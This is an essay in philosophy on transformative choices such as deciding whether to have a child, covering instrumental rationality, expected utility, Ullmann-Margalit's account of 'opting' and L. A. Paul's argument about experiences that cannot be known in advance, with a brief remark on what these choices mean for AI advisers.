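# Transformative choices and the limits of instrumental advice

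## Means, ends and choices that change the chooser

A transformative choice is a choice whose outcome substantially changes what the chooser wants or values. The standard example in philosophy is deciding whether to have a child. Maya is facing that decision and has gone to an adviser who asks her only what she wants and how she can get it. The adviser will look up the price of childcare or her chances of conceiving at thirty-eight, but will not tell her what to want. This is a sensible and respectful way to help with most decisions, but Maya's poses a problem because what she will want depends on what she decides.

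### Ends and means

An end is something a person wants or values for its own sake. A means is whatever the person does to bring the end about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts causes, such as flicking a switch to light a room, but also parts, such as playing one measure of a sonata to play the sonata, and preconditions, such as registering for a conference to attend it. Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve the ends one has. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes and see less of other smokers, and irrational to do nothing about it.

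Maya's adviser reasons this way on her behalf. Instrumental advice, whether from a person or an AI, takes the recipient's ends as given and recommends ways to achieve them. Economists have a related idea, "means paternalism", which Cardiff University's *Nudging for Changing Selves* illustrates with healthy eating. A means-paternalist policy steers people who already want to eat well towards doing so, but doesn't try to make other people want to.

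The classic argument for this modesty about ends comes from David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739–40, he wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he meant desires as well as emotions. On his account, we use reason to discover connections between ideas, as in mathematics, or between causes and effects. But knowing that one thing causes another doesn't move someone who is indifferent to both, so the motive to act has to come from a desire, which reason can only direct.

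Hume adds that a desire does not represent anything. A man's anger no more represents the world as being a certain way than his thirst or his height does. A desire therefore cannot be false, and for Hume only something that can be false can conflict with reason. He allows that we call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person picks means that will not work, but in both cases he faults the judgement, not the desire. This is the basis for his notorious remark that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason.

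Hume himself probably did not believe in instrumental rationality. If an action can never conflict with reason, then neither can failing to take the means to one's own end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several commentators, including Christine Korsgaard, read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, though others dispute that reading. The view now named after him is that all deliberation is about means, with no place for serious reflection on which ends are worth having. Its opponents hold that what people have reason to pursue depends on what is valuable, regardless of what they desire. An adviser who agreed with them could tell Maya that raising a child is worth more or less than she thinks, but hers can't, so the advice she gets depends heavily on which ends her adviser takes as given.

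### The adviser's arithmetic

When outcomes are uncertain, the usual way to compare means to an end is by expected utility, the average of how much a person values each possible outcome of an option, weighted by that outcome's probability.

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid a)\, u(a,s)$$

Here *a* is an option and *s* is a way the world might turn out. The term *p(s|a)* is how likely the person thinks *s* is if she chooses *a*, and *u(a,s)* is how much she values the outcome in which she chooses *a* and *s* comes about. The adviser calculates the sum for each option and recommends the one with the highest total. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes that total as the person's rating of the option as a means to her ends. The formula therefore suits an instrumental adviser well, with the facts entering through the probabilities and her ends through the utilities.

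Maya can stand in for the walker in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. She is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk, and there is a 60% chance of rain. She rates being dry but stuck with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and being dry with her hands free at 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home gives an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the adviser tells her to take it.

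Now suppose she minds the rain less, and rates the same outcomes 4, 2 and 8. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the adviser tells her to leave it. The forecast and her ranking of the three outcomes are the same as before. The advice reversed only because the strength of her preferences changed, so the adviser needs to get *u* right.

That is easy enough when the choice is about an umbrella. Maya will feel much the same about getting wet when she gets home as she did when she set out, so the adviser can use a single *u*.

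### Maya's ratings

For the decision about a child, suppose that each option leads for certain to the life it aims at, so that the sum has only one term. Suppose also, generously, that the adviser knows how Maya rates the two lives today and how she would come to rate them after either choice. The numbers are invented:

| Whose ratings | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Maya now | 4 | 6 |
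| Maya as a parent | 9 | 2 |
| Maya after staying childless | 3 | 7 |

Maya now rates childlessness above parenthood, 6 to 4, so on her present ratings the adviser should recommend it. If she became a parent, she would rate parenthood higher, 9 to 2. If she stayed childless, she would still rate childlessness higher, 7 to 3. Either way, she would endorse the choice she had made. The adviser shouldn't recommend childlessness just because it leads in two of the three sets of ratings, since Maya will only ever have one of the two later sets, and her decision determines which.

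Pettigrew reports that he spent more than a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he had seen this pattern in friends who became parents and came to value time with the new child above time with friends. L. A. Paul, the philosopher whose 2014 book made the subject widely known, calls experiences personally transformative when they change core preferences in this way, and epistemically transformative when they teach something that can be learned only by having them. Parenthood is her main example of both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. The table leaves out the epistemic difficulty because its numbers are assumed to be available. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul, called making them "opting", which Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* contrasts with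 ordinary choosing.

The ratings in the table are what Maya values at each time, before she decides how far to take her other selves into account. Somebody might object that her present ratings already include whatever concern she has for the person she will become, so 6 against 4 settles the choice. Pettigrew answers this objection by separating "local" values, which change over a life, from the "global" values a person should use to make a decision, and he asks how the global values should depend on the local ones. Maya's ratings are local in his sense. If they were global, they would settle the choice, but she would already have had to decide how much weight to give her other selves.

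The table also relies on a common scale for the parent's ratings and the childless Maya's. Doubling every utility and adding 1 doesn't change what the numbers represent, just as temperatures can be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Comparing 4 with 6 in the top row is therefore safe, but comparing the parent's 9 with the childless Maya's 7 is safe only if both women's ratings are on the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how hard it is to justify such a scale for two different people, since no single set of preferences covers them both. Any rule for combining the ratings of different selves would have to justify a common scale.

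An adviser can't settle the matter by asking whether Maya will be glad of her choice afterwards, because she will be glad either way. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, make this point about law and policy, where a common test of a good intervention is whether the people affected judge themselves better off. They argue that in life-changing decisions this test can fail to single out one answer, because people may be happy with whichever option they took. The later approval may also be poor evidence that the choice was good. In later work on nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented), Pettigrew raises the concern that someone nudged into such a change may approve of it only because the nudge altered their values.

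Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines the opposite case, a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. This person would regret either choice in hindsight, whereas Maya would approve of either, so the adviser can't use hindsight to choose in either case.

### Three easier problems

Many hard decisions only look like Maya's. Some of them are hard because the person lacks facts. Hume's example is a man who longs for a fruit he believes is delicious, and stops longing for it when somebody convinces him that it isn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix the tonic with petrol, which she has mistaken for gin. In both cases better information solves the problem without changing the underlying end. Maya may well lack facts too, about money, her health or how her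 partner would share the work, and her adviser can help by correcting the probabilities. But in the table she already knows what will happen, including what will happen to her own preferences, and the rows still conflict.

A person may also be unsure what she wants now. Maya might say 6 and 4 out of habit, or because her friends would, and discover after some honest talk that parenthood matters to her more than she had admitted. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, notes that if utilities are real mental states, as one school of decision theorists holds, people might find out their own by introspection or by imagining the outcomes. He also cites work suggesting that people can learn something about their own utilities from others' testimony. A patient adviser could help a lot here while staying in the instrumental role, since the aim is only to fill in the top row correctly. If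 the talk changes that row to 5 and 5, or even to 6 for parenthood and 4 for childlessness, the recommendation may well change, but this wouldn't show that the top row is the right one to consult.

The third sort of case is the easiest to confuse with Maya's, because something in it really does change. Pettigrew imagines ordering ice cream on Monday for delivery on Friday. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays, so he should order the chocolate. This doesn't require a theory of changing selves, because he wants to enjoy what he eats on both days and only the flavour he enjoys changes. Pettigrew also tells a story about his brother, who loathed broccoli and refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. The story is funny because the brother also cares about enjoying his food, and would enjoy broccoli once he liked it. In both cases the underlying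 end stays the same, so an adviser can treat a future change in taste as one more fact about how to achieve it.

If Maya ultimately wants a happy life, and her ratings only estimate how happy each life would make her, then a stable end covers her change too, and her case is the ice cream case on a larger scale. Some prospective parents may be like that, but many people want to have children, or to remain childless, for its own sake. Pettigrew considers the most general stable end, getting whatever one prefers at the time, and finds it too permissive. In the table, Maya would rate parenthood 9 as a parent and childlessness 7 after staying childless, so this end favours having the child. It would also favour any other change in her values that left her better satisfied, however repugnant she found that change now. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to give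 up valuing it on those terms.

The simplest reply is that the adviser should stick to the top row. On one common theory of reasons, people have reason to do whatever best satisfies their strongest present desires, and critics of Paul point out in Villiger's survey that standard decision theory also uses current preferences. This position is coherent and gives Maya a definite answer, but it doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone. "Take the means to your ends" doesn't specify which of a person's ends count, or at which time, so the restriction to present ends needs a separate argument.

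Pettigrew thinks that choices like Maya's are hard because people want to get what they now value but also have reason to leave themselves room to move away from their current values, which may be narrow. Always using the top row ignores that reason. The adviser also cannot stay neutral by leaving Maya's ends untouched, because her ratings change even if she remains childless, from 6 and 4 to 7 and 3.

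### Why ask this about AI

One proposal for dividing labour between people and AI is that people set the ends and AI supplies the means. Such an AI would have better forecasts than Maya's adviser but the same three rows. Advanced AI may also lead to more such decisions by making available radical enhancement (large changes to a person's mental or physical capacities) and mind uploading (the transfer of a mind to a computer). Either might do more than having a child to change what a person cares about.

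## Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions, 1984 to 2006

Maya's adviser doesn't know how much say to give the person she has yet to become. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who tries to give his future self no say. A young Russian socialist will inherit a great deal of land, which he intends to give to the peasants, but he suspects that his ideals won't last. He signs a document that will hand the land over automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes the passage in which he tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist".

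An instrumental adviser would find nothing wrong with this plan, since the document and the promise are good means to the young man's end. But if the older man wanted to keep his estates, the same adviser would tell him to try to persuade his wife, and that would be good advice too. Each man can be rational given his own ends, so the wife has to decide which of them gets his way. *Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) reports Christine Korsgaard's objection that this puts the wife in an impossible position, because she must wrong either her young husband or her old one.

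The young man tries to spare his wife by declaring his older self a stranger. Parfit held that a person's survival consists in physical and psychological connections, which can weaken over time, and he used the case to present the moral consequences of that view favorably. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the view might be much harder to live by than he allowed.

In Berlin in 1984–85, Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, took up cases like Maya's, in which the decision itself would change the person's ends. The Russian's case is different because his ideals may fade over the years whatever he signs.

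### Small, medium and big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit had started with small decisions. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), she and Sidney Morgenbesser asked what people do when they have no reason to rank the options. If someone holds out a bowl of identical sweets, you may want one but have no reason to take any particular one. If choosing means acting on a reason for preferring one thing to another, then you pick a sweet rather than choose it.

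Picking can be rational even when the options are not alike. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes two other cases from the paper. In one, a treasure lies behind one of two identical doors, so the pick matters a great deal, but the person has no evidence about which door to open. In the other, a traveller could compare hotels but sensibly decides that it isn't worth the time. People often adopt a rule for such cases, such as always taking the left-hand can of soup. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, his review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, points out that an observer would be wrong to conclude that they prefer left-hand cans. An adviser who inferred people's ends from what they took would make the same mistake.

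In her Berlin essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Oxford University Press gives planning the week's groceries as an example of a middle-sized decision, the kind the theory suits. The shopper's tastes are fairly stable and she knows roughly what things cost, so she can weigh one list against another. In a very small decision she has no preference to act on, while in a very big one she may have plenty, but acting on them is likely to change them. Ullmann-Margalit considers only big decisions that shape the decider's own life, which excludes a statesman going to war or a judge passing a death sentence.

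### Four features of opting

Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision a case of opting when it has four features. The first is that it is likely to transform the person's beliefs and utilities. Every choice changes us a little, but here the change is abrupt, and it has to come from the person's own move. Someone whose life is upended by an accident or a stock market crash hasn't opted. One of her examples is the early Zionist pioneers, who left everything behind in the 1920s and went to Palestine to become the "New Jews" of their ideals.

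The second feature is irrevocability. People can usually apologise, pay compensation or go back, with some loss. In opting, they cannot turn back after a certain point, because return is impossible or ruinous. Defectors from the Eastern bloc, another of her examples, were in that position when she wrote. She adds that "going back" may not even make sense once the person who would go back has changed. Someone may wish to be her old self again, but only as she might wish to be someone else, such as a Rothschild.

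Third, the person knows what she is facing. She believes she has a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives, and that the choice will change her core and can't be undone. Edward VIII seems to have believed both when he agonised over whether to give up the throne for the woman he loved.

The fourth feature is what Ullmann-Margalit calls the "shadow presence" of the rejected option. One can tell most of a person's life story without mentioning the options they turned down, but someone talented enough to have become either a concert pianist or a mathematician may go on comparing her life with the one she turned down.

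A person who opts may be choosing between two new lives, as the pianist is, or between a new life and carrying on as before, as Maya is. Ullmann-Margalit remarks that carrying on may not be quite the same afterwards, because the rejected life now casts its shadow over it. This could explain why Maya's ratings moved from 6 and 4 to 7 and 3 even when she stayed childless.

### Converting and drifting

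A person who transforms her life without believing she has a genuine choice is converting rather than opting. She knows that her life is about to change, but she feels compelled. She also tends to condemn her old life as wrong or wicked, whereas an opter may still think well of the option she rejected. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the Apostles were converts, as was Tolstoy when he went to live as a peasant among peasants. Because the difference lies in how the person sees her situation, an onlooker may be unable to tell a convert from an opter.

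Changing one's religion doesn't always count as converting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, so their change of religion was an ordinary decision or perhaps a case of opting. In his Wager, Pascal argues that believing in God is the better bet, inviting unbelievers to opt for the faith after weighing it up. Conversion can also be secular, as when people convert to communism or away from it. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that causes and motives usually explain a conversion, while we expect reasons to guide someone who opts. This makes opting the harder case for a theory of rational choice, because the opter is still asking what she has reason to do.

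A person who is drifting knows that she is making decisions but never realises that they are big. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann on people who end up locked into a career or a marriage by small commitments, without ever definitely deciding on it. Her literary example is Effi Briest, the heroine of Theodor Fontane's novel, who drifts into a brief affair with catastrophic consequences, whereas Anna Karenina opts for her affair. Ullmann-Margalit thinks the drifter is sometimes deceiving herself, because anyone well informed could see where the first step leads.

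Drifting is awkward for instrumental advice because an adviser could approve each small step as a good means to what the person wanted at the time, without anyone ever considering the life as a whole. Agnes Callard's later account of aspiration also doesn't rely on a single moment of decision, but the people she describes are working towards something.

### Old Person and New Person

It might seem that people should be more rational than usual when they opt, because so much is at stake. They should gather more evidence and examine their own wishes more carefully. Ullmann-Margalit grants all of this and still finds a problem, which can be set out in five steps:

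1. An action is rational if it is the best way to satisfy the person's desires, given beliefs that rest on the right amount of evidence, and if those desires and beliefs are each consistent. She takes this definition from the social theorist Jon Elster.
2. Any verdict about whether an action is rational therefore depends on a particular set of beliefs and desires, which she calls the person's "rationality base".
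3. Opting replaces one base with another. The new beliefs and desires may be just as consistent as the old ones, but they disagree with them.
4. One option can therefore be best on the old base and a different option best on the new one.
5. The definition requires consistency within a base but not between two of them, and it supplies no third base from which to compare the verdicts. It gives no reason to prefer either.

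Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three levels of change to answer a decision theorist who could object that people change their probabilities and utilities all the time and the theory can handle it. The lowest level consists of particular probabilities and utilities. If Maya learns that her employer has cut parental leave, she changes one belief and can work out what follows for the others, and Richard Jeffrey had developed a mathematical treatment of such updating. The highest level consists of the principles of rationality themselves, such as maximising expected utility. Opting works at the middle level, changing how a person comes to assign values to beliefs and desires. Ullmann-Margalit compares it to a gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a vase suddenly sees two faces. So many assignments may shift at once, along with what the person notices and counts as evidence,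 that nobody could calculate the new scheme from the old.

Ullmann-Margalit infers that the opter can't predict what her new base will be and has to choose from within "the prison of his present rationality base". This inference goes further than the five steps and is less secure. She returned to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2006), where a footnote describes a man who put off having children because he didn't want to turn into the "boring type" that his friends had become. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person did not want New Person's preferences, but New Person seems to have been pleased to have them. On whether he opted rightly, she asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

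Like Maya with her table, this man knew his new preferences in advance. The problem in the five steps therefore doesn't depend on ignorance about the future, which L. A. Paul later made a large part of her argument. Elsewhere in the article, in a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, Ullmann-Margalit describes opting as "a gamble on one's future self", but the boring father knew how his preferences would change.

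Higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, don't settle the disagreement between Old Person and New Person. Ullmann-Margalit thinks they are crucial to making sense of the story, but both people have them, and New Person's conflict with Old Person's.

### What people do when they opt

Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that people are less careful with big decisions than with ordinary ones, though she did not know how conclusive it was. Some people she asked thought this was right. They believed that a life-changing decision calls for instinct once the basic facts are known, and that calculating would belittle it.

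Two footnotes in *Big Decisions* show why that view is attractive. When the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth was deciding whether to move to another university, she would get halfway through a balance sheet of pluses and minuses, say, "Oh, hell, it's not coming out right!" and then have to find some pluses for the other side. The poet Piet Hein recommended tossing a penny, because while it is in the air you suddenly know what you are hoping for. Both tricks could help Maya with the easier problem of finding out what she wants now.

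Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three senses in which a decision can be rational: optimal, reasonable and merely not mad. Her argument concerns the first. Opters don't have to be mad, and she leaves open whether they can be reasonable, though she suggests they can try to reduce the decision to an ordinary one by taking it in small, reversible steps. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man can live with him first. An academic with an offer from a country she has never seen can teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and by then the final decision may no longer look like opting.

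Taking small steps is sensible advice where it is possible, but it helps less than it seems to. The woman who decides after a year of living with the man has already begun to change, so the decision is partly New Person's. If she stops noticing where the steps are leading, she is drifting. Maya can't become a parent on a trial basis, although she could spend a month looking after a friend's baby. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) lists small steps among several ways to lighten the burden of deciding. Another is to delegate the decision, but whoever decided for Maya would have the same conflicting ratings.

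Chang reads the 2006 article as concluding that the opter can only make a "leap of faith" and opt arbitrarily for one side. That would bring opting close to picking, and the 1977 paper had ended with the question of whether picking might lie at the core of what we are. But the comparison is strained, because someone who picks a can of soup has no reason to care which one she got, while the opter has strong reasons on both sides and lives with the shadow of the option she rejected.

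Ullmann-Margalit ends the Berlin essay by speculating that people find opting hard to face, so they hide from themselves that they are doing it. They may pretend the decision is ordinary, or let one option dominate their thinking until it feels inevitable, which makes opting look like conversion. She thought people might be badly equipped for opting because such decisions are too rare to learn from.

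### What the argument needs

Irrevocability is part of her definition of opting, but none of the five steps uses it. A couple who emigrate with return tickets can fly home, but if a year abroad changes what they want from life, they will make that decision based on their new wants, and their old and new verdicts on the move will still conflict. A novelist who burns her only manuscript does something irrevocable, but if her values stay the same, expected utility can handle the decision. The conflict comes from the change in ends, while irrevocability raises the stakes and rules out the strategy of small steps.

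The argument also doesn't need New Person to be literally someone else. Ullmann-Margalit writes that the opter emerges "a different person", and Ben-Menahem takes her to be questioning whether the old and new values belong to the same person at all. But in a footnote in *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit explains that Parfit writes about personal identity, while she prefers to speak of "personality identity". Chang likewise insists that the same person must exist before and after, since otherwise we couldn't say that the person had been transformed.

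The argument would be weaker if "a different person" were meant literally. If motherhood replaced Maya with somebody else, the parent's 9 for parenthood would be a stranger's rating. Maya might owe the stranger something morally, but instrumental rationality would give her no reason to adopt the stranger's ends, and she would decide rationally by her own ratings of 6 and 4. The Russian wants this result when he asks his wife to think of him as dead. The problem is hard because the parent would still be Maya, and can reasonably expect her wishes as a parent to count.

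Ben-Menahem also attacks Ullmann-Margalit's argument that nobody can justify their most basic norms because all justification relies on them, just as nobody can prove the axioms of a deductive system within it. Ben-Menahem replies that our convictions don't form a deductive system. People can have good reasons for giving up on communism or life on a kibbutz when they see where it has led. That seems right, but it doesn't address the conflict between Old Person and New Person. The Berlin essay allows that the opter's principles of rationality may stay the same, and Maya needn't be disillusioned with anything.

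On this account, opting isn't irrational either. Ullmann-Margalit points out that people can be irrational about something only if there is a rational way of going about it, and she doubts there is one here. She claims that the usual notion of rational choice doesn't cover opting.

Chang denies even that, because she thinks standard theory can include the principle that people should follow their present preferences, provided that these take account of what they can learn about their future ones. Someone who wants to stay childless can talk to parents who were reluctant at first but changed their minds, and look up how often parents' attitudes to work change. The chance that she would be ecstatic as a parent might lead her to prefer, now, to take the risk of having a child, or it might only make her less reluctant. Chang also mentions two other possible principles. One is to rank the old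 and new preferences by those of an ideal self who knows all the relevant facts, and the other is to wait or go step by step.

The theory can therefore give Maya an answer, but the three principles may lead to different ones. If learning about her later ratings doesn't change her present ratings of 6 and 4, she should remain childless under the first principle. The ideal self might agree with the parent, and because Maya is thirty-eight, waiting could take the choice away from her. Elster's definition is compatible with all three principles, so Chang still needs an argument for using one rather than another.

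## L. A. Paul's argument and the dispute over what can be known in advance, from 2013

Chang would have Maya talk to parents who were reluctant at first, but L. A. Paul thinks that other people can't teach her what matters most about being a parent. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child based on what they think having one would be like. The article was online by 2013, when several newspapers and magazines discussed it. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject its main argument but suggest that perhaps no other recent philosophy essay has had more impact outside universities.

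### Valuing a life one has not lived

Paul starts with a couple who have the health and money to have a child and are deciding whether they want one. As guides for prospective parents recommend, they imagine their lives with and without a child and choose whichever seems better. Paul treats this as an informal version of expected utility reasoning. She thinks ordinary people can choose rationally with rough values, but the couple still need some value for each outcome, and that value depends mainly on what it would be like for them to live that life. In her later work she calls this subjective value. The couple may also care about other things, such as passing on their genes, but the experience of parenthood could turn out so good or so bad that it outweighs them.

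Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show why the couple can't work out this value. A scientist called Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson was arguing about whether the mind is physical, but Paul needs only the more modest point that Mary couldn't have known this beforehand. Paul adds that Mary also couldn't have known whether red would delight or frighten her, or how intensely, so she had no basis for putting a value on seeing it.

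People who have never had a child are in the same position, according to Paul, because nothing they have done is enough like carrying, meeting and looking after their own newborn. Her argument has five steps:

1. To choose rationally between two options, a person needs at least a rough value for the outcome of each.
2. In the ordinary way of deciding about a child, those values depend mainly on what each life would be like for the person choosing.
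3. Having a first child is epistemically transformative, so she can't know beforehand what it would be like for her.
4. If she can't know what an experience would be like, she can't rationally put a subjective value on it.
5. She therefore can't rationally decide in the ordinary way, whichever option she prefers.

If this is right, Maya's table should have gaps. She now rates parenthood 4, but she doesn't understand what she is rating. The 4 might match what she would later feel, but Paul would call that luck. Her 6 for childlessness is no use without something to compare it with.

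Decision theorists' rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either, because they still require values, even though they don't require probabilities. Paul illustrates this with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner in an unpromising restaurant can use it to order the steak, because she knows how unpleasant chewy seafood would be. She can't use it to decide whether to try Vegemite, an Australian spread, if she has never tasted anything similar. Even if she lists "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome, she doesn't know how disgusting it would be.

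Paul's argument implies that if someone wanted a child because of what she thought the experience would be like, her deep sadness at being unable to have one isn't rational. Paul accepts this uncomfortable consequence, but adds that the sadness isn't wrong or blameworthy.

The conclusion applies only to people who decide in the ordinary way. Someone who wants an heir or more help on the farm can choose rationally without imagining parenthood at all, and Paul notes that people used to have children for such reasons. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative decisions*, deny that subjective value plays the central role even today, which would undermine step 2. Paul has since said that moral and other objective values matter too, but that they don't settle many personal choices. This is plausible for Maya, whose adviser has found no duty or practical need that settles hers.

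### The vampire's testimony

*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, begins with a hypothetical choice. You have one chance to become a vampire, permanently, through a swift and painless bite. You would gain immortality, new senses and great strength, and look fantastic in everything you wore, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink the blood of farm animals. All your friends, whose interests and lives used to be much like yours, have already become vampires. They love it, and say you would have to become one to understand why.

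Like Jackson's scientist, you can't know what you would be choosing. Your friends' enthusiasm raises a different difficulty, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Dougherty and colleagues quote a later passage from the book about a vegetarian Buddhist neighbour who liked yoga, was bitten against her will, and now loves being a vampire. She may be sincere, and her report may be good evidence that you would love it too. But it is much less clear that she would have been happy with the change before it happened.

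A change of this sort is personally transformative, and it adds three steps to the argument:

6. For most people, having a child is also personally transformative, because it replaces some of their core preferences.
7. If a person's preferences would change, how satisfied she would be afterwards depends on her new preferences, and it doesn't follow that she has reason to choose that outcome now.
8. So even if she knew how satisfied she would be, she would still have to decide which preferences should count.

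Epistemic transformation supports step 3, and personal transformation supports step 6. An experience can cause one without the other. In a talk on the book, Paul imagines a tourist in Thailand choosing between pineapple and durian, a fruit that some people call ambrosia and others compare to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. A tourist who has never tasted durian can't choose by taste, but eating it won't change what she wants from life, so she can flip a coin. Ullmann-Margalit's boring father is closer to the opposite case, since his preferences changed just as he had predicted.

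Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, defines a transformative experience as one that is both epistemically and personally transformative, and in which the epistemic change "scales up into or creates" the personal one. On her account, a mother's preferences change because she learns what it is like to love her own child. This may well be how parents change, but it is a claim about causes. A person could be unable to assign a value to parenthood even if her preferences would stay the same, and she could face a conflict between her old and new preferences even if she knew exactly what parenthood was like. Showing that people can know more in advance than Paul allows would therefore answer the first five steps but not the last three.

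### Surveys and authenticity

Maya's adviser might tell her to stop imagining and look at the data. Paul considers this proposal by dividing people into four groups: parents who are better off than they would have been without children, parents who are worse off, childless people who are better off than they would have been as parents, and childless people who are worse off. If far more parents were better off than worse off, and most childless people would have been better off as parents, it might seem rational to have a child whatever one felt about it.

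The studies that Paul cites, which run up to 2013, don't support this. Parents with children at home reported lower life satisfaction on average than people without, while people who had never had children reported about the same satisfaction as parents whose children had left home. One study found that fathers were more satisfied than non-parents but mothers were not. Paul calls the evidence mixed and controversial. The surveys also don't show which of her four groups each person belongs to, because that depends on how the person would have fared in the life they didn't lead.

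Paul doesn't think better surveys would be enough. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because of statistical evidence that she will be better off without one. She also imagines a world where the evidence favors having children, and Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable, has a child for that reason alone. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because neither woman takes her own feelings into account.

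Paul later used the word "authenticity" for what Sally and Anne lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her replies to critics, an authentic choice rests on values that the chooser has assigned for herself, so other people's values can't take their place. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes this as choosing with understanding. She gives experts more credit there than in the original article, accepting that their advice can supply the missing values. But she gives two reasons why a person should not simply do what the experts say will make her happiest.

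Big choices involve sacrifices. Paul describes a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would let him see. He gets about well by sound and touch, and would probably lose some of that skill in a way his new sight wouldn't make up for. An expert could tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but he still wouldn't know what seeing green is like. Even if he believed he would be happier overall, knowing what the new life was like would help him understand why it was worth the sacrifice.

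Her other reason is that the people who testify have already changed. Everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy, she writes, seems content afterwards, and nobody thinks this is a good reason to have one. The comparison is a little unfair to parents, since a lobotomy damages the brain and we can object to it for that reason alone. But it shows that being content with a change isn't enough to justify choosing it.

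Dougherty and colleagues don't find Anne bizarre. She used to believe that motherhood would make her miserable, but changed her mind after learning how it went for other people. They think Paul conflates two ways a decision can be first-personal. A person can make it by imagining how things would feel from the inside, or she can make it to satisfy her own preferences. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, but a person can pursue her own preferences using evidence from any source.

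That seems right about evidence. If Maya asks a friend who knows her well whether she would enjoy a film, she isn't letting the friend choose her values. But it doesn't help with the lobotomy or the vampires, where the evidence is about how well the outcome would satisfy preferences the person doesn't yet have. Dougherty and colleagues say that Anne has learned how well parenthood would satisfy her preferences, without specifying whether these are her current preferences or the ones she would have as a mother.

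### How much can be known

Several critics think that prospective parents know more about parenthood than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what it is like. Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar argument about babysitting and raising a cat. Nathaniel Sharadin starts instead from facts that anyone can look up, such as that new parents are short of sleep and money. Plenty of people, including graduate students in philosophy, already know what that feels like.

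Paul had anticipated the babysitting reply. Looking after a niece can teach someone how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but she thinks it differs in kind from having a child of one's own, partly because it doesn't set off the same hormonal changes. Her 2019 replies contain an answer that also applies to Sharadin. Paul writes that singing a child to sleep has a different quality when the child is one's own, and that until a person has felt that attachment, she can't know how she will respond to what she has to give up for it. By this reasoning, a graduate student who knows what it is like to be tired still doesn't know what it is like to be tired for the sake of her own baby.

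Paul answered Harman differently, replying that Harman may really have learned what parenthood was like from her earlier experiences. In that case, the transformation had already happened, and having a child wouldn't have been transformative for her. On this view, whether an experience is epistemically transformative depends on each person's history, which protects Paul's definition from counterexamples. But it leaves open how many prospective parents her argument applies to, and Maya would have to examine her own past to find out whether she is one of them.

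Partial knowledge may be enough, since Paul asks only for rough values. Dougherty and colleagues describe a childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children and watching them develop, and doesn't mind the unpleasant chores. He doesn't fully know what it is like to be a father, but he has some grounds for guessing how much he would value it. But his evidence covers only the parts of parenthood that resemble his job. If Paul is right that attachment to one's own child can outweigh everything else, the teacher may know least about the part that matters most. Someone considering an operation to gain sight or hearing has even less to go on, because none of their earlier experience is similar.

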